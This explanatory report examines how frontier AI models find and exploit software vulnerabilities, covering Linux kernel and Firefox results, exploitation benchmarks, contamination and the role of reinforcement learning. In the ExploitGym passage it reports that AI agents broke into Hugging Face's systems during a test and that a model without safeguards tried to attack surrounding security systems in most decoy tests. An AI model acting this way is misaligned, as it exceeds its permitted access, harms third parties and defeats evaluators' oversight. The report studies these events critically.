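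Two groups of agents, which OpenAI calls scouts and analysts, began the run by looking for possible flaws. Later stages checked whether each one was real. The system confirmed 1,724 flaws by triggering them in isolated environments, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026). News reports describe these flaws as "reproduced" by the model, but the system was checking its own finds, unlike the agents in CyberGym.

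It then built working exploits for 948 of the 1,724, or 55%. All of these were local privilege escalations, which let someone who already has an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. An attacker would first need to get that access, so none of these flaws is as dangerous on its own as the ones in PHP. The system failed to exploit the other 776 confirmed flaws in this run, but another model or a person might succeed.

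*AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) puts the cost at about $1,280 per vulnerability. Spread over all 1,724 confirmed flaws, the same total would be closer to $700 each. Both figures cover exploits and patches as well as discovery and, unlike Anthropic's $50, include the cost of unsuccessful candidates. The AI Cyber Challenge had cost roughly $5,000 per flaw a year earlier. OpenAI's total is the API charge for using the model, so it excludes the cost of the engineers who built the system.

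Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that about a third of the 948 flaws were already under public discussion, which leaves a little over 600 that may have been new. The system wrote a patch for every flaw, but the kernel's maintainers still have to decide whether to accept each one, so "patched" in the headline overstates the result. InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent the Linux developers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes.

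OpenAI concludes that stronger models find more vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra adapted for security work, produced 948 working exploits, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Both used the same scaffold, so most of the difference presumably comes from the model.

This is good evidence that the newer model is better at the whole job of finding and exploiting flaws, but less direct evidence that it is better at finding them, because both figures count exploits. GPT-6 Cyber could have produced more exploits by finding more flaws, by exploiting a larger share of those it found, or both. Exploitation certainly played a part, since Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) reports that the system used at least ten previously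 unknown techniques. The 24 exploits that GPT-5.5-Cyber had produced for Linux by June fit the upward trend, though differences in the set-up may explain part of the rise.

A day after the kernel results, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announcement introduced the model to approved customers. According to Bot Mutiny, the company also reported 81 unknown Firefox vulnerabilities, all of which Mozilla classified as high severity. The same work showed that 30 known Firefox problems were more serious than previously thought. In some ways the Firefox result is firmer than the Linux one, because the browser's own developers rated the severity.

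### Which software and flaws dominate

Most of the AI-found vulnerabilities that Anthropic and OpenAI have described are in operating systems, browsers and widely used open-source libraries. A large share are memory-safety flaws. Carlini and colleagues give four reasons why the zero-days in their report are mainly of this kind. Critical software is often written in C and C++, which leave programmers to manage memory correctly. This software has been checked so often that the easy flaws are mostly gone, which makes it a demanding test. Sanitizers can confirm memory errors automatically. The team also had long experience with these errors and could check the results quickly.

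These reasons have as much to do with the researchers as with the model. A team that looks mainly for memory flaws, in code where they are common, will find mostly those. The counts are therefore weak evidence of how well agents find other kinds of flaws. They also come from programs with public source code, which an agent can read, change and run as often as needed.

Memory-safe languages automatically prevent most of these errors, but not all. The virtual machine monitor in which Mythos Preview found a flaw was written in a memory-safe language. Such programs must still handle some memory directly to communicate with hardware, and the flaw was in code that does this.

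Agents have also found serious flaws that involve no memory error. One is Copy Fail, a logic error in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. It affected every major version of Linux released since 2017. Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes for reporting flaws, says that an AI system from the security firm Theori found it in about an hour, from a single prompt. That hour may not include other searches that found nothing, just as the $50 figure for OpenBSD didn't. A sanitizer wouldn't normally catch a flaw like this, so the system must have recognised it some other way.

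Far less has been published about permission errors, such as the one that let a Lunary user delete somebody else's project. These errors are common in websites and business software. The program runs as written, but the code allows something it shouldn't. An automatic check can't recognise the error unless somebody has specified who should be allowed to do what. OpenAI has tested its models on web applications without giving them the source code, and InternetUA reports a success rate of 40.3% for GPT-6 Cyber. That test score doesn't show whether the model has found unknown flaws in websites that people use.

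The published results also include few flaws in closed-source software. Carlini and colleagues did some exploratory work on such software, but most of the flaws they could describe were in open code. Netskope, a security company, used an OpenAI model to search its own Windows products (*Teaching OpenAI 5.5 to Hunt Memory Corruption Bugs*, 2026). It could give the agent the source code, a way to build and run the software, and detailed reports of each crash. The agent found several memory errors, including one that crashed the Windows kernel. An outsider would have had to work from the compiled program, without most of that help.

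Companies that sell closed software can search it in the same way, but they don't have to publish what they find. Apple and Microsoft were among the first partners to receive Mythos Preview for defensive work. Anthropic expected partners to share information with each other "to the extent they're able", and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and the fixes it could disclose.

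## How far can the counts and test scores be trusted?

Anthropic's count of thousands of zero-days and OpenAI's count of 948 kernel flaws are the companies' own figures, and outsiders have been able to check only some of the reported flaws. A reported flaw may not exist, may already be known, or may be too minor to matter. Tests on known flaws avoid some of these problems because the testers have the answers, but such tests mostly measure something other than discovery.

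### Which findings are real

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to search Firefox for bugs and reported 112 to the browser's developers. All were real, according to Carlini and colleagues. This is unlikely to be luck, since a method that was wrong 2.6% of the time would have only about a one-in-twenty chance of getting all 112 right. Mythos Preview's search of FFmpeg had also produced no false alarms by April 2026.

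Both results depend heavily on sanitizers. In the badge printer, the space for a name ends after 20 characters, so a sanitizer would stop the program as soon as it tried to write the 21st. This check doesn't depend on what the printer is for or who may use it. If an agent reports a flaw that doesn't exist, it can't produce an input that triggers the check, and anyone who doubts a report can run the input again.

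A sanitizer error shows only that a particular input makes the program misuse memory. An attacker might be unable to get that input to the program, or might be able to do no more than crash it. Sanitizers also detect only certain classes of error.

Logic flaws often produce no sign that such a tool can detect. Suppose the badge printer lets any visitor reprint anyone else's badge. This is a serious flaw if badges open doors, but a convenience if they only show names. Many projects have no written rules about what each user may do, so a tool has no rule to test.

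Trail of Bits has tried some partial substitutes, which OpenAI describes in its June report on Patch the Planet. Trail of Bits engineers had agents write tests based on projects' published specifications, then looked for places where the software departed from the specifications. They also fed the same inputs to several programs that implement the same protocol and investigated any differences in behaviour. A difference suggests that one of the programs has a bug, but someone still has to work out which one and whether the bug affects security.

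This may be why the two companies describe their models' accuracy differently. Anthropic reports no false positives among memory errors that a sanitizer confirmed. OpenAI, whose project looked for a wider range of flaws, says frontier models produce a high volume of false positives. Trail of Bits engineers reproduced the evidence for each finding, removed duplicates and reassessed severity. They also compared findings with each project's threat model, a statement of the attacks the software should withstand. A finding can fail that comparison even if the agent described the code correctly, because the project may never have promised to protect against that attack.

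Checking findings takes time, even for people who trust the model. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* reports that when Carlini presented the flaw, he said he was holding back hundreds of other kernel findings because he had not yet validated them.

### How serious they are

Anthropic's main evidence on severity comes from 198 reports that experts it hired reviewed by hand. The experts gave the same severity rating as Claude in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues say that if this rate held for the remaining reports, Anthropic would have more than a thousand further critical vulnerabilities and thousands of high-severity ones.

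That assumption is very uncertain. Anthropic had thousands of findings, so the 198 that experts reviewed were at most a tenth of them. They were not a random sample, because the team sent the most severe findings to the experts first, and Claude's ratings could be less reliable for less severe ones. If the experts saw Claude's rating before giving their own, some of the agreement may come from that. Still, a model that habitually exaggerated severity would have agreed with the experts much less often, so the review is good evidence about the most severe findings.

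OpenAI's kernel run provides a different kind of evidence because the system tried to exploit what it found. The numbers for most stages come from Radar Digital, and the last row comes from OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), a Russian-language report on the same run.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 2,308 |
| Flaws triggered in an isolated environment | 1,724 |
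| Working exploits that gave full control | 1,169 |
| Distinct flaws behind those exploits | 948 |
| Exploits that also worked in a hardened set-up | 21 |

About a quarter of the suspected flaws failed the first check. OpenAI later looked for variants of the same problem and reduced the 1,169 exploits to 948 flaws, so counting exploits would have given a total 23% higher. The system also produced 291 demonstrations that leak information from the kernel, so some of the confirmed flaws missing from the final total were still usable.

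The exploits worked on a standard Linux distribution with its usual protections on. The hardened set-up was the one Google uses for kernelCTF, a contest in attacking the kernel, and it exposes much less of the kernel to an attacker. Only 21 of the 948 exploits, about 2%, worked there. Nearly all these flaws therefore matter to the owner of an ordinary Linux machine, but someone who runs a locked-down server has much less to worry about. Still, 21 is a lot by the contest's standards, since entrants had demonstrated only 26 exploits of this kind in all of 2026.

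The amount spent also affects the comparison between models. GPT-5.6 Sol's July run found 166 exploitable flaws and cost $513,690. The newer model's October run found 5.7 times as many but cost $1.21 million, or 2.4 times as much. That is still a large improvement, particularly after three more months of fixes to the kernel, but some of the increase may reflect a bigger search.

### Whether anyone already knew

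When Anthropic announced its results in April 2026, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, which left outsiders with very little to examine. Expert review and private disclosure take time, so the low share doesn't suggest that the rest were false.

Anthropic tried to make up for this by publishing hashes of some of the documents it was keeping private. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice nobody can later create a different file with the same code. Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. For flaws reported by the day of the announcement, that period ended by August 20. Hashes can show that Anthropic had a document on a given date, but not that the document is correct or that the flaws Anthropic chose to hash are typical of the thousands it counted.

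OpenAI's figures give more detail about what others knew. Radar Digital reports that by the end of the ten days of running and analysis, 61 of the 948 kernel flaws had fixes in the kernel, another 43 had patches in preparation, and 299 were under public discussion. If no flaw belongs to more than one of these groups, they total 403 (43%), leaving 545 that nobody else was visibly dealing with. If the 299 include all the flaws in the other two groups, 649 remain. Linux developers had done some of this work independently, so the 948 vulnerabilities found can't all be counted as zero-days.

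Two searchers can find the same flaw at about the same time. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* reports that this happened with Dirty Frag, a flaw that lets an ordinary Linux user take full control. Hyunwoo Kim had reported it privately, and the details were to stay secret until May 12 so that developers could prepare patches. On May 7 an unrelated third party broke the secrecy, and Kim published before the full set of patches was ready.

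In The Register's *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*, Christopher Robinson, chief security architect at the Open Source Security Foundation, estimated that roughly 30% of reported Linux security bugs were duplicates because of AI. If his estimate is right, adding up the totals announced by different companies would count many flaws more than once. The duplicates are also some evidence that the reported flaws are real, because two people are unlikely to imagine the same flaw independently.

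### What maintainers say

The kernel's own records are a useful check on the companies' claims because they count fixes that the maintainers accepted. The records use CVEs, entries in a public catalogue that gives each vulnerability its own number. In August 2026 Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, published a graph of CVEs per release. *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026), another Russian-language report, puts the average at about 500 for versions 6.9 to 6.19. The number passed 1,000 with version 7.0 and 1,500 with version 7.2. Kroah-Hartman confirmed, when asked, that the graph shows flaws fixed rather than flaws introduced.

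He also joked that some random tools seemed to have become slightly better at finding bugs in recent months. The catalogue gives some support for that. Four entries for an Intel graphics driver, for example, credit AI-assisted code analysis, and Intel's security staff confirmed the results. But the graph doesn't show how much of the increase came from AI, or how many of the fixes were for dangerous vulnerabilities.

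The kernel team assigns a CVE to any fix that might matter for security, because almost any kernel bug could affect security under some conditions and it is often unclear whether an attacker could exploit it. A threefold rise in CVEs could therefore include a much smaller rise in serious flaws. The rise also doesn't mean that Linux has become less safe, since the flaws were there before anyone counted them.

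Short-term jumps are an even less reliable sign of new discoveries. On July 19 and 20, 2026, the team published 432 kernel CVEs in 31 hours. Kroah-Hartman explained that six weeks of conferences and holidays had created a backlog, and that he had used a weekend to clear much of it (*За 31 час разработчики Linux опубликовали 432 сообщения об уязвимостях ядра*, 2026). In SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026), Jan Schaumann of the internet company Akamai says that reviewing and patching each flaw individually is becoming impractical. He suggests weekly updates to every machine as one option, but admits that large organisations would find this hard.

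The maintainers seem to complain mainly about volume. The headline of *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* (Tom's Hardware) quotes them as "completely overwhelmed". Many models besides Anthropic's and OpenAI's now produce reports. For example, TechSpot (2026) credits GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with helping to uncover more than 1,000 critical flaws in major open-source projects.

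The developers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data over networks, are among the first participants in Patch the Planet, where maintainers see only reviewed findings and decide which patches to use. Their participation suggests that they think reviewed reports are worth having, but it provides little evidence of how accurate the models' findings are before review.

### CyberGym and the reproduction of known flaws

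Counts of new flaws also can't show what share of a program's flaws the agent found, even with more checking, because nobody knows how many it missed. Finding 20 flaws is impressive if the program had 25 and much less so if it had 2,000. A test on known flaws provides that total.

CyberGym measures how well agents can reproduce 1,507 known flaws in 188 projects. In the first version of the paper, Wang and colleagues reported a best score of 11.9%, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the final version, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.9%, and GPT-5 scored 22.0% when it could reason at length before acting and 7.7% when it couldn't. All of these scores are far below Mythos Preview's 83.1%.

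Scores from different years are not fully comparable, because they depend on how much each agent may spend and how many attempts it gets. In one early experiment, four agent programs used GPT-4.1 with a budget of about $2 per flaw. Each reproduced less than 10% of the flaws, but together they reproduced 18.5%. More attempts could therefore explain some of the progress since then, but hardly a rise from 22% to 83%.

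The choice of flaws matters more for discovery, because Wang and colleagues took all of them from OSS-Fuzz, where a fuzzer had already found each one. They are also all errors that sanitizers can detect, mainly in C and C++ code. The collection therefore leaves out permission errors like the one in Lunary and memory flaws that fuzzers miss, such as the 16-year-old one that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg. An agent could score 100% on CyberGym and still be poor at finding the flaws that fuzzers miss, where a new method would be most useful.

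In CyberGym, agents trying to reproduce known flaws accidentally wrote inputs that triggered ten unknown ones. Agents then searched 431 projects freely and found 25 more. The paper gives the total as 34, although these figures add up to 35. Developers had patched ten of the new flaws by the time of publication. The free search found about one new flaw for every 17 projects, while the best agents at the time reproduced about one known flaw in five.

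The free search was not a benchmark, because a fair test of discovery would be very expensive. Luck plays a large part in any search, so fuzzing researchers recommend running each test 30 times, for 24 hours each time. Doing that for all 188 CyberGym projects would take more than 15 years of running time per model. Many machines could share the work, but the testers would still have to pay to run a language model for that long.

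### Two tests of exploitation

ExploitBench and ExploitGym both measure exploitation, as described in the first section, so neither score shows how well an agent searches for flaws. ExploitBench even gives the agent the developers' fix, which shows roughly where the flaw is. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that ExploitBench's automatic scoring tests for 16 separate abilities, from reaching the faulty code to running any command the attacker chooses. For the more advanced abilities, it runs the exploit several times with the program's memory arranged differently each time, so an agent can't pass by copying an address that worked once.

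ExploitBench gives each model 300 turns and three trials. A second version also prompts the model to continue if it stops too early and warns it when its turns are running out. Across both versions, Mythos Preview took full control on 21 of the 41 flaws, three more than in Lee and Brumley's paper. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but the benchmark's creators checked the results and transcripts.

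Within four months, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%. The test can't distinguish between models that solve everything in it, so it will be of little use for measuring later models.

ExploitGym is harder and broader. Its 898 known flaws come from OSS-Fuzz projects, Chrome's V8 engine and the Linux kernel. An agent must use its exploit to retrieve a secret code that it shouldn't be able to read. A judging model then decides whether the agent used the intended flaw. Mythos Preview retrieved the code on 226 tasks, but it used a different flaw on 69 of them, so it passed both checks on 157. Opus 4.6 retrieved the code on 36 tasks and used the intended flaw on only 15.

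In the 69 unintended successes, the agent had to find the flaws itself, so an exploitation test can include some discovery that the official score doesn't show. Some of these flaws may have been easier to exploit than the one the agent had been given. The successes aren't evidence of 69 zero-days, because old versions of software contain many flaws that developers have since fixed.

An agent can also succeed by attacking the test. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an ExploitGym test. OpenAI later added decoys to the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did. To trust a high score, testers therefore need to know how the agent got the secret code as well as whether the code is correct.

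### Old flaws in the training data

All of these tests use flaws that have been public for some time, so a model may be reproducing an answer from its training data, a problem called contamination. Even a partial answer that identified only the function the developers repaired would remove most of the search.

Wang and colleagues looked for contamination in CyberGym by comparing each model's success rate on flaws made public before and after its training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 11.9% of the older flaws and 12.1% of the newer ones, while GPT-4.1 fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The researchers saw no strong evidence of contamination, which is reasonable, but the newer group was small. If it held about 150 flaws, GPT-4.1's fall amounts to only about six fewer successes, too few to show whether memory helped.

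The check also doesn't cover newer models. The vulnerabilities in CyberGym became public between January 2017 and April 2025, and the dataset itself is now public, so all of it could be in the training data of a model trained in 2026. Mythos Preview's 83.1% may be almost entirely genuine, but the 2025 comparison can't show whether it is.

One remedy is to use recent flaws. For SCONE-bench, a test involving smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer digital money), Cheng and colleagues used 12 attacks reported after every tested model's training data ended. Each agent had to find the flaw in a contract and exploit it in a simulation. Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 and took $35 million in simulated money, about $15 million more than the next-best model. OpenAI similarly replaced ExploitBench's flaws with 20 from the summer of 2026. Astra took full control much more often than GPT-5.6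 Sol on that set too, while writing far less text, so its lead over the older model doesn't depend on old flaws. These sets have to be small because few suitable flaws appear in a few months, and they go out of date when the next model is trained on newer text.

Researchers can also look at how a model solved a task. Seunghyun Lee, one of ExploitBench's creators, studied an exploit that Mythos Preview wrote for a V8 flaw from 2023. It was more reliable than the published ones and used an approach that Lee and another expert had once discussed privately and dismissed as too complicated. According to Lee, no public information described the technique for that flaw, so the model can't simply have copied it. This is persuasive for one exploit, but an expert can't examine every success this way.

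Zero-days avoid the problem more completely, because nobody has written about them. That holds only if the flaw was unknown, so the duplicates in the Linux reports matter here too. An agent with internet access could find a public discussion of a flaw and report it as a discovery. Anthropic guarded against this by disconnecting the agents' containers from the internet. A model can still use what it has read about similar flaws, but that doesn't make the discovery less genuine, since human experts do the same.

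## How much of the ability comes from reinforcement learning?

An agent that finds a zero-day can't have copied the answer, so it must have some general skill at finding flaws. That skill may be a by-product of general training in programming and reasoning, or it may come from RL on security tasks. Much of what looks like the model's skill may instead come from the scaffold around it and the number of attempts that researchers can pay for. These explanations could all be partly true, but they are hard to test because announcements of the strongest models describe results in far more detail than training, and most studies that fully describe their training use much weaker models.

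### A by-product of general training

Anthropic credits general training for Mythos Preview's security abilities. Carlini and colleagues write that the company "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities", which they say resulted from improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. They say the same improvements made the model better at both repairing and exploiting flaws.

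Training an agent to fix bugs could plausibly help it find vulnerabilities because the two jobs overlap. A programmer who receives a bug report has to find the faulty code, work out which input causes the failure, run the program and check the result. Someone searching for a vulnerability does most of the same things. For example, an agent that has learned to investigate why a badge printer garbles long names is close to noticing that long names overwrite memory.

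The size of the jump between models also fits the view that the ability came from general improvement. Opus 4.6 had built only two working exploits in a Firefox experiment. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, it built 181 and got partway to one in 29 more attempts. But the experiment measured exploitation, not discovery, and the result would have been the same if Anthropic's general training had happened to include more work resembling security research.

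Anthropic's statement rules out only training intended to produce these abilities. The model could still have been trained on security exercises among a large number of programming tasks, or on text that describes old vulnerabilities.

General training now includes a lot of RL, so RL may still have contributed to the ability. OpenAI says in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 that its reasoning models learn to reason through RL, and in its account of GPT-6 Astra it mentions changes to its grading during RL. Anthropic doesn't explain in its statement how Mythos Preview got better at coding and working alone, but RL on programming tasks is the usual way to achieve that. If Anthropic did the same, much of the model's security skill could come from RL even if none of it came from RL on security tasks.

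*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes such general RL in unusual detail. Xiaomi trained two large models on a mixture of 68% programming tasks, 13% visual design, 12% use of other software tools, 4% security and 3% following long contexts. During RL, the larger model's score on DeepSWE, a test of long programming jobs, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. Even without the security tasks, this model would have spent most of its RL reading, running and changing unfamiliar code.

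There is some evidence that programming practice alone is not enough. In *Antares*, Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues (2026), most of them at Cisco, gave models a project with a known flaw and a description of the general type of weakness, and asked which files contained the flaw. They scored the answers from 0 to 1, deducting points for missed files and wrong ones. CodeScout-14B, which its developers trained by RL to find the code that a bug report refers to, scored 0.044. Antares-3B, which is about a fifth of the size and which Vijay and colleagues trained on security material, scored 0.223. Finding the cause of a reported bug seems rather different from recognising a weakness when nobody has reported symptoms.

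The two models also differ in their starting point and in the tools they were used to, so training on security may not explain the whole gap. Skill did carry over from security to ordinary bugs. Antares-3B stayed competitive with specialised models at locating the code behind ordinary bug reports, although its training had included no such reports. Large general models can also do well at the security task. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.048, and its later GPT-5.5 scored at least 0.221, about the same as Antares-3B. It is unclear from the scores whether GPT-5.5 acquired this skill from ordinary programming or from security tasks in its training.

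### Training aimed at security

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI says it has trained models specifically for this work. *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* introduces GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with further training in specialised tasks such as finding zero-days and combining several exploits into one attack. The announcement of GPT-6 Cyber, the security version of Astra, describes the model as "trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities" while staying within the limits that researchers set.

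These descriptions cover the aim of the training but not the method. RL was probably part of it, given how OpenAI trains its other reasoning models, but the company could also have trained the model to imitate records of successful searches. The descriptions also leave unclear whether the practice tasks involved unknown flaws or only known ones.

The published results don't isolate the effect of this training either. GPT-6 Cyber produced 948 kernel exploits and GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 with the same scaffold, but Sol is an older general model, while GPT-6 Cyber is a newer model with added security training. Some of the gain must come from its base model, Astra, which had already found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system before OpenAI adapted it. Bot Mutiny reports that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym and GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1%. Both models had security training,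 so the difference comes from a better base model, better security training or both.

Security training can also raise a model's results without adding skill, by making it more willing to do the work. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse fewer requests that could serve either attackers or defenders. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026) reports that the model completed 95% of such requests in an internal test. A model that declines part of a job will find fewer flaws than an equally skilled model that doesn't, so a fair comparison has to remove refusals from both.

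Xiaomi describes its security training in much more detail. The tasks come from the tens of thousands of flaws that OSS-Fuzz has recorded. For each one, the model receives the source code, a compiled version that it can run, the type of memory error and the name of the function where the crash must happen. The model must write an input that causes that crash, and a simple automatic check compares the crash's type and location with the original record.

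At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks. If security made up 4% of every step, that is about 63 security tasks and 1,000 attempts per step. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that both models improved steadily on MiMo Cyber Bench, the company's own security test, as RL went on. The larger model has about a trillion weights, and its run cost $2.6 million. The smaller has 310 billion weights. This is good evidence that a modern model's security score can rise during RL.

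This result is weaker evidence that the security tasks caused the rise, because the models practised programming 17 times as much as security tasks, and did both during the same period. Xiaomi included the security tasks presumably because it expected them to help, but measuring how much they helped would require a second run without them.

The tasks are also very different from discovery because they specify which function to crash, which is more than CyberGym's short descriptions usually reveal. The model gets plenty of practice at working out what input will reach a given piece of code, but almost no practice at deciding where to look or recognising that a program has no flaw worth reporting.

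### What smaller studies measured

Three academic and industry studies from 2026 report results from different stages of training. All three use known flaws, but their tasks differ.

In *Graph Is the Verifier*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained VulAgentRL, a model with 7 billion weights, to judge whether a single function is flawed. The model can look up related parts of the program, such as the code that calls the function. The researchers used 1,122 functions from 275 projects, and no project was used for both training and testing. Each function came in two versions, from before and after the developers fixed it.

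The Antares models are smaller still, with 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights. They search a whole project for the files that contain a known flaw. Vijay and colleagues tested them on 500 tasks from 290 projects.

In *Mastermind*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 35 billion weights to write short plans for reproducing a vulnerability. Each plan suggests where to look, what sort of input to build and how to check it. A second model, whose weights stay fixed, carries out the plan. They trained the planner on 260 CyberGym tasks and used 200 others for testing.

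| Model and measure | Before training | After supervised training | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulAgentRL, correct verdicts (Li and colleagues) | 52.3% | 54.5% | 63.3% |
| Antares 350M, score for finding files (Vijay and colleagues) | Near 0 | 0.108 | 0.135 |
| Antares 1B, same score | Near 0 | 0.188 | 0.209 |
| Antares 3B, same score | Near 0 | 0.198 | 0.223 |
| Mastermind planner with GPT-5.5, flaws reproduced (Du and colleagues) | 72.5% | – | 84.5% |

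Supervised training here means having the model imitate worked examples, usually from a stronger model. It came before RL in all of the studies, and in Antares it produced most of the improvement. Imitation raised the 3B model's score from almost nothing to 0.198, and RL then added 0.025. The design of the supervised stage also mattered more than RL did. When Vijay and colleagues left out an extra exercise that helps the model interpret the results of its commands, the 3B model's score before RL was 0.164, a drop of 0.034.

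VulAgentRL gained more from RL, but how much depended on what the researchers rewarded. When they rewarded only the correct verdict, accuracy rose from 54.5% to 56.7%. If the test set held about a tenth of the functions, that is roughly five more correct verdicts, which could easily be luck. Accuracy reached 63.3% only when the model was also rewarded for naming the right type of weakness and for pointing to the same evidence as Claude Opus 4.7, which had supplied the worked examples. Part of the gain during RL therefore came from further learning from a stronger model rather than from trial and error alone.

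The result is also less impressive than it looks. Random guessing would get 50% of the verdicts right. The researchers' stricter measure counts only the cases where the model judges both versions of a function correctly, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. On that measure, VulAgentRL scored 26.4% after supervised training and 37.8% after RL. On 648 functions from a separate collection, RL raised accuracy by only 1.6 points, to 57.0%.

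Most functions in a real program are fine, so the most useful test for someone searching for unknown flaws is one with realistic proportions. When safe functions outnumbered flawed ones by 16 to 1, only 11.4% of the functions that VulAgentRL flagged were flawed. That was up from 6.8% before RL, but a person would still have to check about nine flagged functions to find one flaw. VulAgentRL beat Opus 4.7 on the main test, but Opus saw only the function itself, and Li and colleagues judged that 72% of a sample of 138 flawed functions couldn't be assessed without looking at other code.

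Mastermind's planner helped every model it was paired with. Compared with an untrained planner, it raised the share of flaws reproduced from 45% to 60% with GPT-5.4 mini, from 72.5% to 84.5% with GPT-5.5, and from 58.5% to 71% with GLM 5.1. Its practice runs used only GPT-5.4 mini, so at least some of what it learned carries over to other models. Du and colleagues credit the gain to RL, but the planner also had supervised training, and this comparison doesn't separate their effects. The test flaws also come from the same collection of 188 projects as the training flaws, so familiarity with particular programs may have helped.

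### Why reinforcement learning needs a head start

Li and colleagues also tried starting RL with the original model, without supervised training. The model never looked anything up, and its reward hardly changed. It could answer "flawed" or "safe" immediately and be right about half the time, so it never produced a proper investigation for the training to reinforce.

*Reinforcement Building*, a 2026 study by Lbath, Delaitre and colleagues at NIST and Université Grenoble Alpes, had a similar result in repairing known flaws. They used RL to train Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, on repair tasks that it could solve less than 5% of the time. After 3,584 attempts, nearly all of which earned a reward of zero, the model had not improved significantly.

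These failures matter for discovery because success is even rarer there. RL on discovery is therefore most practical for models that can already find flaws fairly often. A developer could get a weaker model to that point with worked examples, easier tasks or rewards for partial progress. Du and colleagues rewarded partial progress because rewards for full success alone would have been too rare.

### The scaffold and the amount of search

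Mastermind also shows how much a model can gain without training. GPT-5.5 reproduced 23.5% of the flaws in a single attempt and 63% with eight independent attempts at each flaw. When each new attempt could use notes from the earlier ones, it reproduced 77%, with fewer than half as many attempts in total because it could stop once it succeeded.

The trained planner then raised this to 84.5%, 7.5 points above the best result without one. Repeated attempts and notes had added 53.5 points. The proportions were similar for GPT-5.4 mini, where the trained planner added 7 points to a search with notes, and for GLM 5.1 it added 4. Someone who compared a single attempt by the untrained model with the finished system could easily credit training with gains that came from repeated attempts.

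Lbath and colleagues make the most direct comparison between RL and a better scaffold, though for repairing flaws rather than finding them. They started with Gemma-4-31B, another Google model, in a basic scaffold. They trained one copy of the model with RL. For another copy, they left the weights unchanged and had Claude Opus 5.5 improve the scaffold after reading records of the model's successes and failures. Both methods used the same pool of 153 known flaws, and the test used flaws outside that pool.

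The model repaired 45.5% of the test flaws with the basic scaffold. RL raised this to 57.5% after 384 attempts, while the improved scaffold raised it to 77.7% after 190. RL took 1,408 attempts to match the improved scaffold. The smaller Gemma model, which had learned nothing from RL, rose from 4.8% to 40.8% with a scaffold made for it.

The larger model's main problem was that it ran out of time or steps before submitting a repair in 45% of its attempts, usually because it kept repeating the same command. The new scaffold interrupted these loops and let the model start again with a note about what it had learned. It also made the model write down a hypothesis before each command, but it didn't teach the model anything new about vulnerabilities.

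The comparison somewhat favours the scaffold. Opus 5.5 is a much stronger model than either Gemma, and it could read the developers' repairs to the practice flaws while improving the scaffold. The RL run's only feedback was whether each attempt had succeeded. A repair task also begins with an input that triggers the flaw, so the agent knows a flaw exists and can check whether it has fixed it. An agent searching for unknown flaws has neither advantage, and a scaffold that keeps it working longer may mostly prolong its search in the wrong place.

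Longer searches can make results worse. Vijay and colleagues varied how many commands GPT-5.5 could use to look for flawed files. Its score improved slightly between 15 and 30 commands, then levelled off, and fell sharply at 100, when the model had collected more suspicious files than it could sort through.

The scaffold can't explain the largest differences between the strongest models. Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Cyber both did far better than the older models, even though Mythos Preview searched with the same simple scaffold that Anthropic had used before and GPT-6 Cyber used the same scaffold as Sol.

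The model's contribution can also be hard to separate from the scaffold's. In Anthropic's scaffold, the model read the files and gave each one a rating from 1 to 5, and the search started with the files it rated most likely to contain flaws. A weaker model in the same scaffold would probably have searched the files in a worse order.

### New skill or greater reliability

Researchers also disagree about what RL does to a model in general. Some think it mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally, while others think it can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

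The best-known argument that RL mainly makes models more reliable comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models overtook them when both were given very many attempts. The researchers concluded that RL had made good solutions more frequent and the models' attempts less varied, but had not produced new solutions.

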